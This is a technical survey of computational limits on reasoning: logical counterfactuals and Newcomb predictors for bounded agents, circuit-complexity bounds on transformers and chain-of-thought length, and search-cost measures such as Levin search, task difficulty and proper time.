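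Sam Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a stronger version that adds the axiom that everything PA proves is true. Let X be a statement with no proof or disproof shorter than some length $L$. Action $a$ pays 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and action $b$ pays 5. The agent takes $a$ only if it finds a proof shorter than $L$ that $a$ pays 10. It finds none, so it takes $b$. But once we add the axiom that the agent takes $a$, there is a very short proof that the payoff is 10, because the agent must have found a proof that $a$ pays 10, and everything PA proves is true. The same argument works even if X is false and $a$ would have paid 0.

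One participant in the discussion defended this answer, arguing that related programs may depend on the same mathematical facts, and that predicting what those programs would do may require some reasoning from an action to those facts. The post now includes a note that the revised conjecture fails.

*Counterfactual Induction* tries a different ratio, dividing the length of the shortest contradiction after a statement is added to the axioms by the length before. A statement that leads quickly to a contradiction gets a low value. But if neither a statement nor its negation shortens the contradiction, both get a value of 1. Further conditions make the two values add up to 1, but the values still need not behave like probabilities. For example, if exactly one of four events will happen, the conditions appear to allow a value of one half for every statement of the form "one of these three events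 will happen". The values of the four such statements then add up to 2, but their probabilities would have to add up to 3.

### When more search makes the outcome worse

In Newcomb's problem, one box contains $1,000. A second box contains $1 million if a predictor has concluded that the agent will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An agent with more computing power than the predictor can work out what the predictor has concluded. The agent then knows what the second box contains, and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the second. If the predictor can foresee this reasoning, it leaves the second box empty.

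*Agents That Can Predict Their Newcomb Predictor* formalises two cases using PA and ZFC, the stronger axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. In one, the agent searches all proofs in PA, while the predictor searches proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. Whether the second box is full or empty, the agent eventually proves what it contains and takes both boxes. ZFC has a short proof that this will happen, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

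In the other case, the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length, and the predictor searches all proofs in PA. Because the agent's computation is limited, a PA proof can trace it step by step. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the predictor will fill the box exactly when the agent takes only that box. The agent proves that this choice pays $1 million and finds no proof of a better outcome, so it takes only that box and gets the money.

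A longer search can thus make an agent worse off, even though it lets the agent prove more. An agent facing a weaker predictor might do better by stopping its search while the predictor can still follow its reasoning, but an agent that always stopped early would do worse on problems where further search helps.

### Learning without settling every question

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose an agent that can act without a proof. They consider a choice between a guaranteed payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit, which is probably infeasible. If no feasible calculation can predict the digit better than chance, the sensible choice is the guaranteed 0.6.

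Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and estimates its reward each time. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory sets two conditions. First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a growing total.

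An auction can meet both conditions. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, and the highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but a small allowance lets them bid again occasionally. In repeated choices between a certain payment and a bet on a digit of π, the agent learns to take the bet when the payment is below one half and the payment when it is above one half, provided that the digits are unpredictable in the required sense.

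The agent learns only from the options it takes, so it does not have to prove what reward the others would have given. For example, suppose it must choose between $a_0$, which gives a reward of one half, and $a_1$, which gives 1 if the agent's program chooses $a_0$ and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice in advance, and so would know that the other option was better. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent gets 0 whenever it takes $a_1$, so it learns to choose $a_0$. In repeated versions of Newcomb's problem, it learns to take one box.

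The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, but its guarantees hold only in the limit of infinitely many decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that no theory can specify how an agent should best use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem.

Logical induction, a related theory, assigns prices to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The prices must be set so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits with limited risk. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that this theory sets no upper bound on what a reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will take. Similarly, the results on FairBot_k and bounded inductive rationality prove that agents with limited resources can cooperate or learn to choose well, but do not predict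 when an actual system will do so.

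## Circuit size and the number of steps a language model must write

A language model computes each token with a fixed number of layers, however long or difficult the input is. By treating the layers as a circuit, researchers can use complexity theory to work out which problems the model cannot solve in a single pass, and how many intermediate tokens it would need to solve them.

### Size, depth and the class TC⁰

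Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. For two bits $x$ and $y$, the circuit "(x or y) and not (x and y)" computes the answer. Its size is 4, because it uses one OR, two ANDs and one NOT. Its depth is 3, because the inner AND, the NOT and the outer AND must run in that order.

A circuit for eight bits can keep a running total, taking in one bit at a time. This requires seven copies of the two-bit circuit in a row, for a size of 28 and a depth of 21. The circuit can instead combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one remains. This also requires seven copies, but they run in three rounds, so the depth is only 9. With 1,024 bits, the running total has a depth of 3,069 and the pairwise circuit has a depth of 30.

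Threshold gates, which output 1 when at least $k$ of their inputs are 1, make the circuit even shallower. For three bits, one gate tests for at least one 1, another for at least two and another for three. The number of 1s is odd if the first gate outputs 1 and the second does not, or if the third does. For longer strings, the same design needs more gates, but its depth stays at four.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of this kind can solve with polynomial size and constant depth. The table lists it with neighbouring classes, all of which also require polynomial size.

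| Class | Depth for inputs of size $n$ | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | constant, with ANDs and ORs of any number of inputs | adding two numbers |
| TC⁰ | constant, with threshold gates as well | parity, multiplying two numbers |
| NC¹ | proportional to $\log n$, with two inputs per gate | combining many shuffles of five cups |
| NC | a fixed power of $\log n$ | matching jobs to slots |
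| P | unlimited | evaluating a given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. Parity is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰, so AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰. Most of the limits on language models depend on the conjecture that TC⁰ is also smaller than NC¹, which *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes as widely believed.

### One pass through a transformer

The transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted average of the lists at earlier positions, and a small network transforms the result. Each layer processes all positions at the same time. A longer text adds work to each layer but does not add layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that information therefore travels at most $L$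 steps in one pass through a model with $L$ layers.

Threshold gates can compute the sums and products in a layer in constant depth if the numbers have limited precision. The number of layers is fixed, so the whole pass also has constant depth. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) credits William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal with proving that transformers that write no intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that if the number of bits per number stays constant as the input grows, such transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, which would rule out parity.

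Tracking shuffled cups is a standard example of a problem that one pass probably cannot solve at every length. Five cups stand in a row, the input lists $n$ shuffles of their positions, and the task is to find where every cup ends up. Applying the shuffles in order takes $n$ steps. Two successive shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle, so neighboring shuffles can instead be combined in pairs repeatedly, which reduces 1,024 shuffles to one in ten rounds.

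Ten rounds is far fewer than 1,024, but the number of rounds still grows with $n$. If threshold circuits of constant depth could solve the problem, TC⁰ would equal NC¹. With two cups, the problem is parity, since one needs to know only whether the number of swaps was odd. Constant depth is also enough for three or four cups, but researchers expect it to fail for five or more.

If the usual conjectures hold, other problems outside TC⁰ include deciding whether a route exists from one point to another in a network of one-way links, and evaluating a given circuit.

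These statements describe what happens as $n$ grows without limit, and for the cups the number of layers needed grows slowly. If a transformer needed four layers for each round of the tournament, 40 layers would be enough for 1,024 shuffles and 80 for about a million. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a deep model that has learned the tournament to fail on a sequence of ordinary length.

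### What written steps add

A model that writes tokens before answering does not need the tournament. After each shuffle it writes down the current arrangement, one of only 120. To write the next one, it needs only the last arrangement and the next shuffle. Each token becomes input to the next pass, so the chain of dependent operations grows with the length of the text.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* shows that a constant-depth transformer that writes $T$ steps can solve any problem that circuits of size $T$ can solve, even if the transformer's numbers have a constant number of bits. Such a transformer can write one token per gate. The token's position determines which gate comes next and where its inputs are, attention fetches the two input values, and the model writes the gate's output as a 0 or a 1. The 37-operation circuit that checks a three-job timetable would take about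 37 tokens.

This construction stores the circuit's wiring in the model's information about positions, so it may need a different transformer for each input length, which theorists call a non-uniform family. A real model has one set of weights for all lengths. However, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes, in summarising earlier work, that polynomially many steps are also enough to take uniform models from TC⁰ to all of P.

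A very short chain adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), work from 2024 showed that transformers stay within TC⁰ when the number of steps is proportional to $\log n$, or within AC⁰ if the precision is also constant. This is because a short chain has few possible contents. If each token is a 0 or a 1 and $n$ is 1,024, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens, and a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel to find the one the model would have written. A chain of 1,024 tokens has $2^{1024}$ possible contents, which is too many to check this way. Any problem outside TC⁰ therefore needs a chain that grows faster than $\log n$. For the cups, this leaves a wide gap between the proven minimum and the $n$ steps of the obvious method.

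### Lower bounds for particular problems

Amiri and colleagues closed that gap for several problems by studying a simpler kind of transformer, in which each attention head (one of several attention mechanisms in a layer) picks out a single position instead of averaging over many. They proved that the number of steps for parity, multiplication and finding the median must grow at least in proportion to $n$. For reachability in a network without cycles, with $|E|$ links and $|V|$ points, the minimum grows in proportion to $|E|\log|V|$, which is roughly the length of the network's written description. In every case, there is a method that comes within a logarithmic factor of the bound.

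Parity and multiplication are in TC⁰, so threshold circuits need no intermediate steps for them. The restricted transformer does need them because each of its attention heads reads only one position, and so cannot count the ones in a string as an averaging head in effect can. Real language models average, so the bounds do not strictly apply to them. But Amiri and colleagues took up the question because experiments suggested that ordinary transformers also need written steps for parity and multiplication. The restricted transformer may therefore be the better guide to how much a model has to write, even though the circuit class describes the real architecture more accurately.

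*Reasoning about Reasoning* addresses the same question in terms of bandwidth, roughly the number of tokens a model must attend to at once. A chain of thought lowers the bandwidth a task requires, because the model can combine a few items, write down the result and continue from it. On this view, written steps can be necessary even for problems that need little depth.

All of this concerns whether a model can be right on every input. A model that failed only on a few contrived inputs would still be useful, so *Ceiling of a Task* bounds accuracy instead. A transformer run a constant number of times is a shallow circuit, so it cannot beat the best accuracy that any shallow circuit reaches on the task. If a model exceeds that accuracy by using a chain of thought, no shallow computation could have written the chain, even approximately. Later parts of the chain must depend on earlier ones, in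 a sequence that gets longer as the input does. The tokens need not be readable to a person or describe the model's reasoning faithfully.

The cups show why the ceiling can be low even for typical inputs. One can disguise any sequence of shuffles as a random one by inserting a random shuffle and its reverse between each pair of neighbouring shuffles, then merging them into the shuffles on either side. A shallow circuit that did well on random sequences would then do well on all sequences. *Ceiling of a Task* trained small transformers from scratch on problems of this type. With a chain, they answered every question correctly at every length tested, but erasing the chain reduced their accuracy to chance.

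### Can parallel computation replace sequential steps?

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) extends the argument from transformers to computation in general. Some problems seem to require a long sequence of dependent steps that parallel work cannot shorten. One example is repeated squaring, which means squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some large $N$, and doing the same to the result, a million times over. Nobody knows how to combine two squarings into one step that takes no more computation than either, so there is no known counterpart to the tournament for cups. The paper also lists cellular automata (grids of cells that change by a fixed rule), physical systems, sequential decisions and some question answering.

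It also cites Amdahl's law, which limits how much parallel hardware can speed up a computation. If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, the whole job can run at most ten times faster, however many processors are used. Running many copies of a model in parallel is limited in the same way, because if each copy makes a single pass and a vote decides the answer, the whole system is still a constant-depth circuit. Parallel attempts can still help by giving the model more chances to guess well.

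*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) adopts the serial hypothesis for tasks such as improving code and fixing bugs over many rounds, and notes that current chips are better suited to tasks that split into independent parts. Better software can remove some overhead but can do little about how running time grows with sequence length.

We can usually only conjecture that a problem is inherently serial, because someone may later find a shortcut. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, June 2026) reported that Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf had found a shortcut for matching problems such as the workshop's timetable. Their method takes time polynomial in $\log n$ on polynomially many processors, which settled a question open since the 1980s. Parallel algorithms that used random choices already existed, so the result was not a complete surprise. Evaluating a circuit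 is a much safer example of a serial problem. It is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P.

The conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ could also turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had stood since 1999 when it was refuted in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

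### What training finds

A theorem that some transformer can solve a problem means that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* examines this for a task in which a model must follow a chain of links. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with any fixed number of layers and no written steps has an average reward that stays below the maximum by a constant amount on some inputs. A single layer is enough if the transformer can write steps.

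The training rewards only a correct final answer, and many strategies earn a high reward. An efficient model follows the chain link by link, while an inefficient one moves around the chain for a long time before reaching the end. As the paper's title indicates, this training leads to step-by-step reasoning, but only with the right data. The data could matter because an untrained model that picks each link at random from two candidates will complete a chain of three links once in eight attempts, but a chain of 30 links only about once in a billion. Without short chains to learn from, it would hardly ever be rewarded for completing a chain.

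The small-scale experiments are more encouraging. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* reports that written steps greatly improved accuracy at combining shuffles, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, especially for models with few layers. Theory predicts this effect for these tasks, and the researchers knew a correct sequence of steps for each. For most goals outside the laboratory, nobody knows the smallest circuit or the shortest adequate chain. A trained model may also write a chain far longer than the minimum, so measuring its token use does not establish the minimum.

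### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and then at OpenAI proved a lower bound on circuit size that depends on no conjecture. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which the workshop from the start of this report can illustrate. Give each job a row and each slot a column, and write 1 where the job may use the slot:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \mathrm{PERM}(A) = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

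The sum runs over every way $\sigma$ of giving the jobs different slots. Each product is 1 if all its pairings are allowed and 0 otherwise, so the permanent counts the valid timetables, and here it is 3. The determinant has the same terms, but half of them have a minus sign, and for this matrix it is 1.

The minus signs allow terms to cancel, and computers can calculate determinants of large matrices quickly. No comparable method exists for the permanent. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, even for matrices of zeros and ones. He also proposed studying it with algebraic circuits, which use only addition and multiplication, starting from variables and constants. Fortnow gives the definitions in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). VP contains the families of polynomials, with polynomially many variables and polynomial degree, that algebraic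 circuits of polynomial size can compute. VNP contains those of the form

$$f_n(x) = \sum_{e \in \{0,1\}^m} g_n(x,e)$$

where $g_n$ is in VP and $m$ is polynomial in $n$, so the sum may have exponentially many terms. The determinant is in VP. The permanent is in VNP, and Valiant proved that if it were also in VP, the two classes would be equal.

Anthropic's proof shows that any algebraic circuit for the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix has size at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ for some constant $c > 0$, which eventually exceeds every polynomial in $n$. OpenAI's bound has the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3. According to Aaronson, both proofs seem to compress a small circuit that is assumed to exist and then use diagonalisation, an old technique that builds an object that differs from every item on a list. The bounds hold for all number systems except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent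 and the determinant are equal.

A few months earlier, such a result had seemed distant. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a new circuit lower bound for the permanent, which Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, singled out as the result most exciting to him. The bound was proportional to $n^2 \log\log n$, barely more than the $n^2$ entries a circuit has to read.

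The November bound is still far below the size of the best known circuits, about $2^n$. It is also weak for matrices of ordinary size. If $c$ were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, the bound would exceed $n^3$ only for matrices with more than 134 million rows.

The result also does not carry over to ordinary computers or language models. An algebraic circuit can only add and multiply, whereas a Boolean circuit can examine individual digits and make comparisons. Fortnow stresses that VP ≠ VNP does not imply even the corresponding statement for Boolean circuits, which is weaker than the claim that problems in NP need large Boolean circuits. A transformer with limited precision that writes $T$ tokens amounts to a Boolean circuit whose size is polynomial in $T$ and $n$. If the permanent needed Boolean circuits larger than any polynomial, a model computing it would need a chain of thought longer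 than any polynomial, but the algebraic bound does not establish that the permanent needs such circuits.

Proving that P and NP differ would mean ruling out every efficient algorithm, including neural networks. Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that one would have to show that every possible set of weights fails on a problem such as finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network. He sees no good approach to this. Aaronson thinks a proof is not far off. Two days after the permanent result, he reported two more lower bounds proved by AI. One, described in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), shows that multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^{9/4}$ operations, which matches the best algorithm. The other settles, to within a small factor, how many linear gates a Fourier transform needs.

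VP ≠ VNP has almost no consequences for the planner, because it concerns counting all the valid timetables exactly and the workshop needs only one. Finding one is a matching problem, which is in P and now also in NC. Even a planner who wanted a rough count could get it in polynomial time, using a randomised algorithm that estimates the permanent of any matrix without negative entries.

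## Search cost: how much must be tried before a solution is found

A circuit's size and depth measure the work of carrying out a known method. Someone with a new goal often has to find a method first, and search cost measures the work of finding it. Search cost depends heavily on how the searcher chooses what to try, as the two workshop planners showed.

### Running every program

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search that assumes nothing about a problem except that a program can check a proposed answer. It runs every possible program and checks the outputs. Some programs never stop, so the search cannot run them to completion one after another. It gives each program a share of the time instead, with larger shares for shorter programs. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out the steps:

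1. Start with a budget of $t = 2$ steps.
2. Run every program of at most $\log_2 t$ bits. A program of length $l$ gets $t/2^l$ steps, which must also cover checking its output.
3. Stop if an output passes the check.
4. Otherwise, double $t$ and go back to step 2.

With a budget of 1,024 steps, a three-bit program runs for 128 steps and a ten-bit program for one.

To see how long this takes, suppose that no program's code is the beginning of another's. The shares $1/2^l$ then add up to at most 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality, so a round with budget $t$ takes at most $t$ steps. If the search succeeds in the round with budget $T$, all the rounds together take $2 + 4 + \dots + T$ steps at most, which is less than $2T$. Now take any program of length $l$ that solves the problem and passes the check in $t^*$ steps. It succeeds once $T/2^l$ reaches $t^*$. Since the budget doubles each time,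 this happens before $T$ reaches twice $2^l t^*$, so

$$\text{search time} < 4 \cdot 2^{l} \cdot t^*$$

Chedid's version has a 2 instead of the 4 because he assumes the last budget is exactly large enough. Either way, the search time is at most a small constant times $2^l t^*$.

The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the tightest bound comes from the one with the smallest product $2^l t^*$. A 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps gives a bound of about 4 billion search steps, while a 30-bit program that runs ten times as fast gives a bound of about 430 billion.

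The factor $2^l$ does not grow with the size of the instance. If P equals NP, Levin's search would therefore find satisfying assignments for SAT formulas in polynomial time, even if nobody knew which program solved them. In practice, the factor makes the search useless unless a very short program solves the problem. A 1,000-bit solver, about 125 characters of code, gives a factor of about $10^{301}$.

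Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory, suggested in 1985 that a machine should build new solvers out of references to old ones. If ten stored routines with ten-bit names could replace those 1,000 bits, the factor would fall to about $10^{30}$. Marcus Hutter's 2002 algorithm instead looks for a proof that some program is correct and fast. This replaces the factor of $2^l$ with a factor of 5, but adds other terms, one of which is exponential in the length of the proof.

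### Kt: length plus the logarithm of time

The logarithm of $2^l t$ is $l + \log_2 t$. Levin used this sum to define the complexity of a string $x$:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) + \log_2 t : \text{program } p \text{ outputs } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps} \,\}$$

An extra bit of program counts the same as a doubling of the running time, because each doubles the search.

Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, however long it runs. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low $K$ because a short loop can print it. The loop needs at least a trillion steps, which adds about 40 bits to the string's $Kt$.

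No algorithm can compute $K$ for every string. A computer can find $Kt$ by running Levin's search until the string appears, but Pass (2026) points out in *The Value of a Prompt* that limits on running time do not make such measures easy to compute. He cites hardness results, some from his own work with Yanyi Liu, that connect the difficulty of computing time-limited versions of $K$ to one-way functions, which are easy to evaluate but hard to reverse.

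### How hard is a task?

Most goals don't ask for one particular string. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, extends the idea to anything a person, animal or machine might attempt. He defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable policy and verify it. A policy is a program that chooses actions. It is acceptable if its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least $1 - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. In full,

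$$\text{difficulty} = \min_{\pi} \left[\, L(\pi) + \log_2 S(\pi) + \log_2 B(\pi) \,\right]$$

where $L$ is the length of the policy $\pi$, $S$ is the number of steps it takes per trial, and $B$ is the number of trials needed to confirm that it is good enough.

His running example is a test that researchers have given to dolphins, sea lions and other animals. The subject sees two panels of dots of various sizes and must choose the one with fewer dots. A short program can do fairly well without counting, by testing random points in each panel and choosing the panel that looks less dark. It is right 57.5% of the time with one point per panel, 74.6% with 10, 85% with 50 and 86.8% with 100. The difficulty of the task therefore depends on the pass mark. At 50%, a program that always chooses left is enough. At 80%, a common standard in such studies, sampling about 50 points is enough. A pass mark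 of 100% rules out sampling and requires a longer program that counts the dots.

Verification matters because a lucky run can make a bad policy look good. Hernández-Orallo estimates $B$ from the variance of the scores and the margin by which the policy beats the pass mark:

$$B = \frac{z^2 \times \text{variance}}{\text{margin}^2}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96. With a pass mark of 80%, confirming the 50-point policy takes about 200 trials. Confirming the 100-point policy takes only about 100 because its margin is larger, but each trial takes twice as long, so the total work is nearly the same. Confirming a policy that scores exactly 80% would take infinitely many trials.

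Like the complexity classes, this definition applies to a whole family of problems, since a stored answer solves any single case. To compare two division problems, Hernández-Orallo looks at the best policies for division in general as the pass mark rises from a lenient start. An instance is as hard as the first of these policies that gets it right. An unusual instance that needs a more elaborate policy is therefore harder than one that fits a simple general rule.

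### Complex environments with easy goals

Legg and Hutter also combine Kolmogorov complexity with goals, but they measure the environment and not the solution. They define an agent's universal intelligence as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it does well in only one fairly complex environment.

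Legg and Hutter intend this weighting to treat environments "according to their complexity, not their difficulty". They accept the usual view that a problem is hard if its simplest good solution is complex, and they describe an environment that is complex but easy. It has a rich and complicated structure but always pays the maximum reward, so an agent that does nothing achieves a perfect result. They weight by complexity because they want to reward agents for following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the observations, and that principle concerns the complexity of the world.

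The two measures can also diverge in the other direction. Hernández-Orallo (2013) notes in *Complexity distribution of agent policies* that very simple rules in games, cellular automata and mathematical conjectures can lead to extremely intricate solutions. He therefore calls an environment easy if many simple policies do well in it. His approach is the relevant one for measuring how hard a goal is, because a long description of the workshop, with details of every machine and customer, would make the environment more complex without making the timetable any harder to find.

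### Proper time

Levin's search tries programs in order of length. A language model works differently, choosing each step with some probability that depends on what it has written so far. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, adapt Levin's measure to such systems. If $h$ is a path from the problem to a solution, $T(h)$ is its number of steps and $\nu(h)$ is the probability that the system takes it, they define the "proper time" as

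$$\tau = \min_{h} \frac{T(h)}{\nu(h)}$$

The measure divides the length of a successful run by the probability of success because the length alone can be misleading. Suppose the only way to find a 20-bit password is to try all of the roughly one million possibilities. A program could instead guess the first ten bits at random and try the 1,024 endings. Its successful runs take at most 1,024 steps, but only one run in 1,024 succeeds, so the ratio is still about a million.

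The evidence that this ratio measures real work comes from a tree-search algorithm. Each partial solution is a node in a tree, with a branch for every possible next step. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) shows that always extending the most probable node can fail. If the first step into an endless chain has probability one half and every later step is certain, every node in the chain has probability one half, and the search never reaches a solution with probability one quarter. The paper's algorithm, Levin tree search, extends the node with the lowest ratio of depth to probability. This ratio rises along the chain, so the search eventually leaves it.

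Let $c$ be the lowest ratio of any solution. Ratios only rise along a path, so the search reaches this solution before it visits any node with a ratio above $c$. Every end point of the tree explored so far therefore has a depth of at most $c$ times its probability. Each end point's depth equals the number of nodes on the path to it, and these paths cover the explored tree. The number of nodes is therefore at most the sum of the depths, which is at most $c$ times the sum of the probabilities. The end points lie on separate branches, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the search has visited at most $c$ nodes.

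Proper time is thus an upper limit on the work and can be well above the actual amount. The planner who sets nine true-or-false variables by tossing a coin takes any given path with a probability of 1 in 512. The proper time is $9 \times 512 = 4{,}608$, but the whole tree has only 1,023 nodes. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) adds a lower bound on the number of nodes the algorithm visits. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the same algorithm to trees in which each node is a "thought" written by a language model.

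Counting a single path also ignores the other solutions, so Achille and Soatto give a second formula for goals that can be reached in many ways. If $F(t)$ is the probability of reaching any solution within $t$ steps, then restarting every $t$ steps takes $t/F(t)$ steps on average, and the search cost is the lowest value of this ratio. Three timetables satisfy the workshop's rules, so the search cost falls to $9 \times 512/3 = 1{,}536$ steps, which matches the random planner's 171 tries of nine choices each.

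The best time to restart depends on $F$, which the searcher usually doesn't know. Michael Luby and colleagues showed in 1993 that a fixed schedule of run lengths (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on) gives an expected running time within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Some such schedule is necessary because a search that never restarts may run forever. For example, a run that ends quickly 99% of the time and otherwise never ends has an infinite average length.

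### Ten steps, one of them unlikely

Suppose an agent needs ten steps to reach a goal and has a 90% chance of choosing each one correctly. It gets all ten right with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so the proper time is $10/0.35$, or about 29 steps. If one of the ten steps is instead an unusual idea that the agent would try only once in 10,000 times, the probability falls to about 0.000039. The proper time then rises to about 258,000 steps, even though the solution is still ten steps long.

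This calculation assumes that the agent learns whether it has succeeded only at the end. If it could check each step before going on, it would repeat only the steps it got wrong. The nine ordinary steps would together take ten tries on average and the unusual one 10,000, for a total of 10,010. Hernández-Orallo makes a similar point about a policy with two 20-bit parts, which takes about a trillion tries to find as a whole but only about 2 million if the task gives separate feedback on each part. Checks along the way can therefore affect a goal's difficulty more than its length does.

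A hint can have the same effect. If it raises the probability of the unusual idea from 1 in 10,000 to 90%, the proper time falls by a factor of 9,000, back to 29. The base-2 logarithm of 9,000 is about 13, so the hint provides about 13 bits.

### What training data are worth

Achille and Soatto apply this reasoning to everything a system has learned. Let $\nu(h|D)$ be the probability of a solution path after training on data $D$. The path has the same length before and after, so the lengths cancel:

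$$\log_2 \frac{\tau(h)}{\tau(h|D)} = \log_2 \frac{\nu(h|D)}{\nu(h)} = I_\nu(h:D)$$

The quantity on the right is the information the data share with the solution, measured by the system's own probabilities. It is the number of bits by which the data shorten the system's description of the path. Ten bits make the search 1,024 times as fast. If training makes the path less likely, the information is negative and the search slows down.

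Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the theorem follows by simple algebra from the definition of proper time. The theorem also compares a path only with itself, so it leaves out the speed a system gains by learning to replace a hundred steps with one call to a software tool. Achille and Soatto discuss such gains separately.

They also ask how much speed-up is possible. If the old tasks and the new one are independent draws from some process, the old tasks can help with the new one only by revealing facts about that process. The shared information then cannot exceed the length of the shortest description of the process, so learning helps most in a complicated world. For human language, they assume that the information shared by two long stretches of text grows as a power of their length, with an exponent of about 0.8. The possible speed-up then keeps growing as solutions get longer. They calculate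 that solutions of 10,000 tokens require about 100,000 tokens of training data, but describe this as a clear underestimate for a model trained from scratch.

A system with no limit on its time needs none of this information. It could play perfect chess by searching every line of play, without having learned anything about the game. Achille and Soatto call such a system a savant, and argue that tests should measure success per unit of time or computation. By that standard, knowing which goals an AI system has achieved is little help in judging how hard they were for it unless we also know how much computation it used.

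### Measuring the cost in advance

How much a searcher must try before finding a solution depends on what it knows. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021) gives the extreme case of a tree that branches in two at every step and has one solution, at depth $d$. If all branches look equally likely, the paper's bound on the number of nodes visited is $(d+1)2^{d+1}$, or about 44 million for a depth of 20. A searcher that can recognise nodes on the right path visits 21 nodes at that depth.

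The choice of reference computer can multiply the search time, even though, as theorists often reply, it changes Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits. A difference of 13 bits, negligible in theory, separates a search of 29 steps from one of 258,000. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proves the same fixed bound for a related measure of the complexity of tasks, and also notes that access to a trained model can only reduce that complexity.

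All these measures also need a way to recognise success. Achille and Soatto restrict their theory to goals that a program can check, such as passing a set of software tests, and call this restriction narrow. If a goal is impossible, like the four-job timetable, no path leads to it, so its proper time is infinite.

The hardest problem is estimating how much search a goal will take before anyone has reached it. Hernández-Orallo writes that the most difficult part of estimating a task's difficulty is finding the best policy for it. Calculating proper time likewise requires the probability of a path that nobody has found yet. One could run the system many times and count the successes, but in the ten-step example with the unlikely idea, 10,000 runs would have about a two-in-three chance of producing none. Pass notes that when success depends on exponentially rare lines of thought, such an estimate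 can take exponentially many samples.

He proposes a measure for language models that is easier to estimate. As the model thinks about a problem, a program interrupts it after every token and calculates the probability that the model would now write a given result. Dividing the computation used so far by that probability gives the expected computation needed to produce the result from that point. The program keeps the lowest such value in each run and takes the median over many runs. The logarithm of this median is a version of $Kt$ with the language model in place of the computer. A prompt's value is how much it lowers that logarithm. If the program does 1,000 runs with the prompt and 1,000 without it, there is at least a 97% chance that both estimated medians lie between the true 45th and 55th percentiles.

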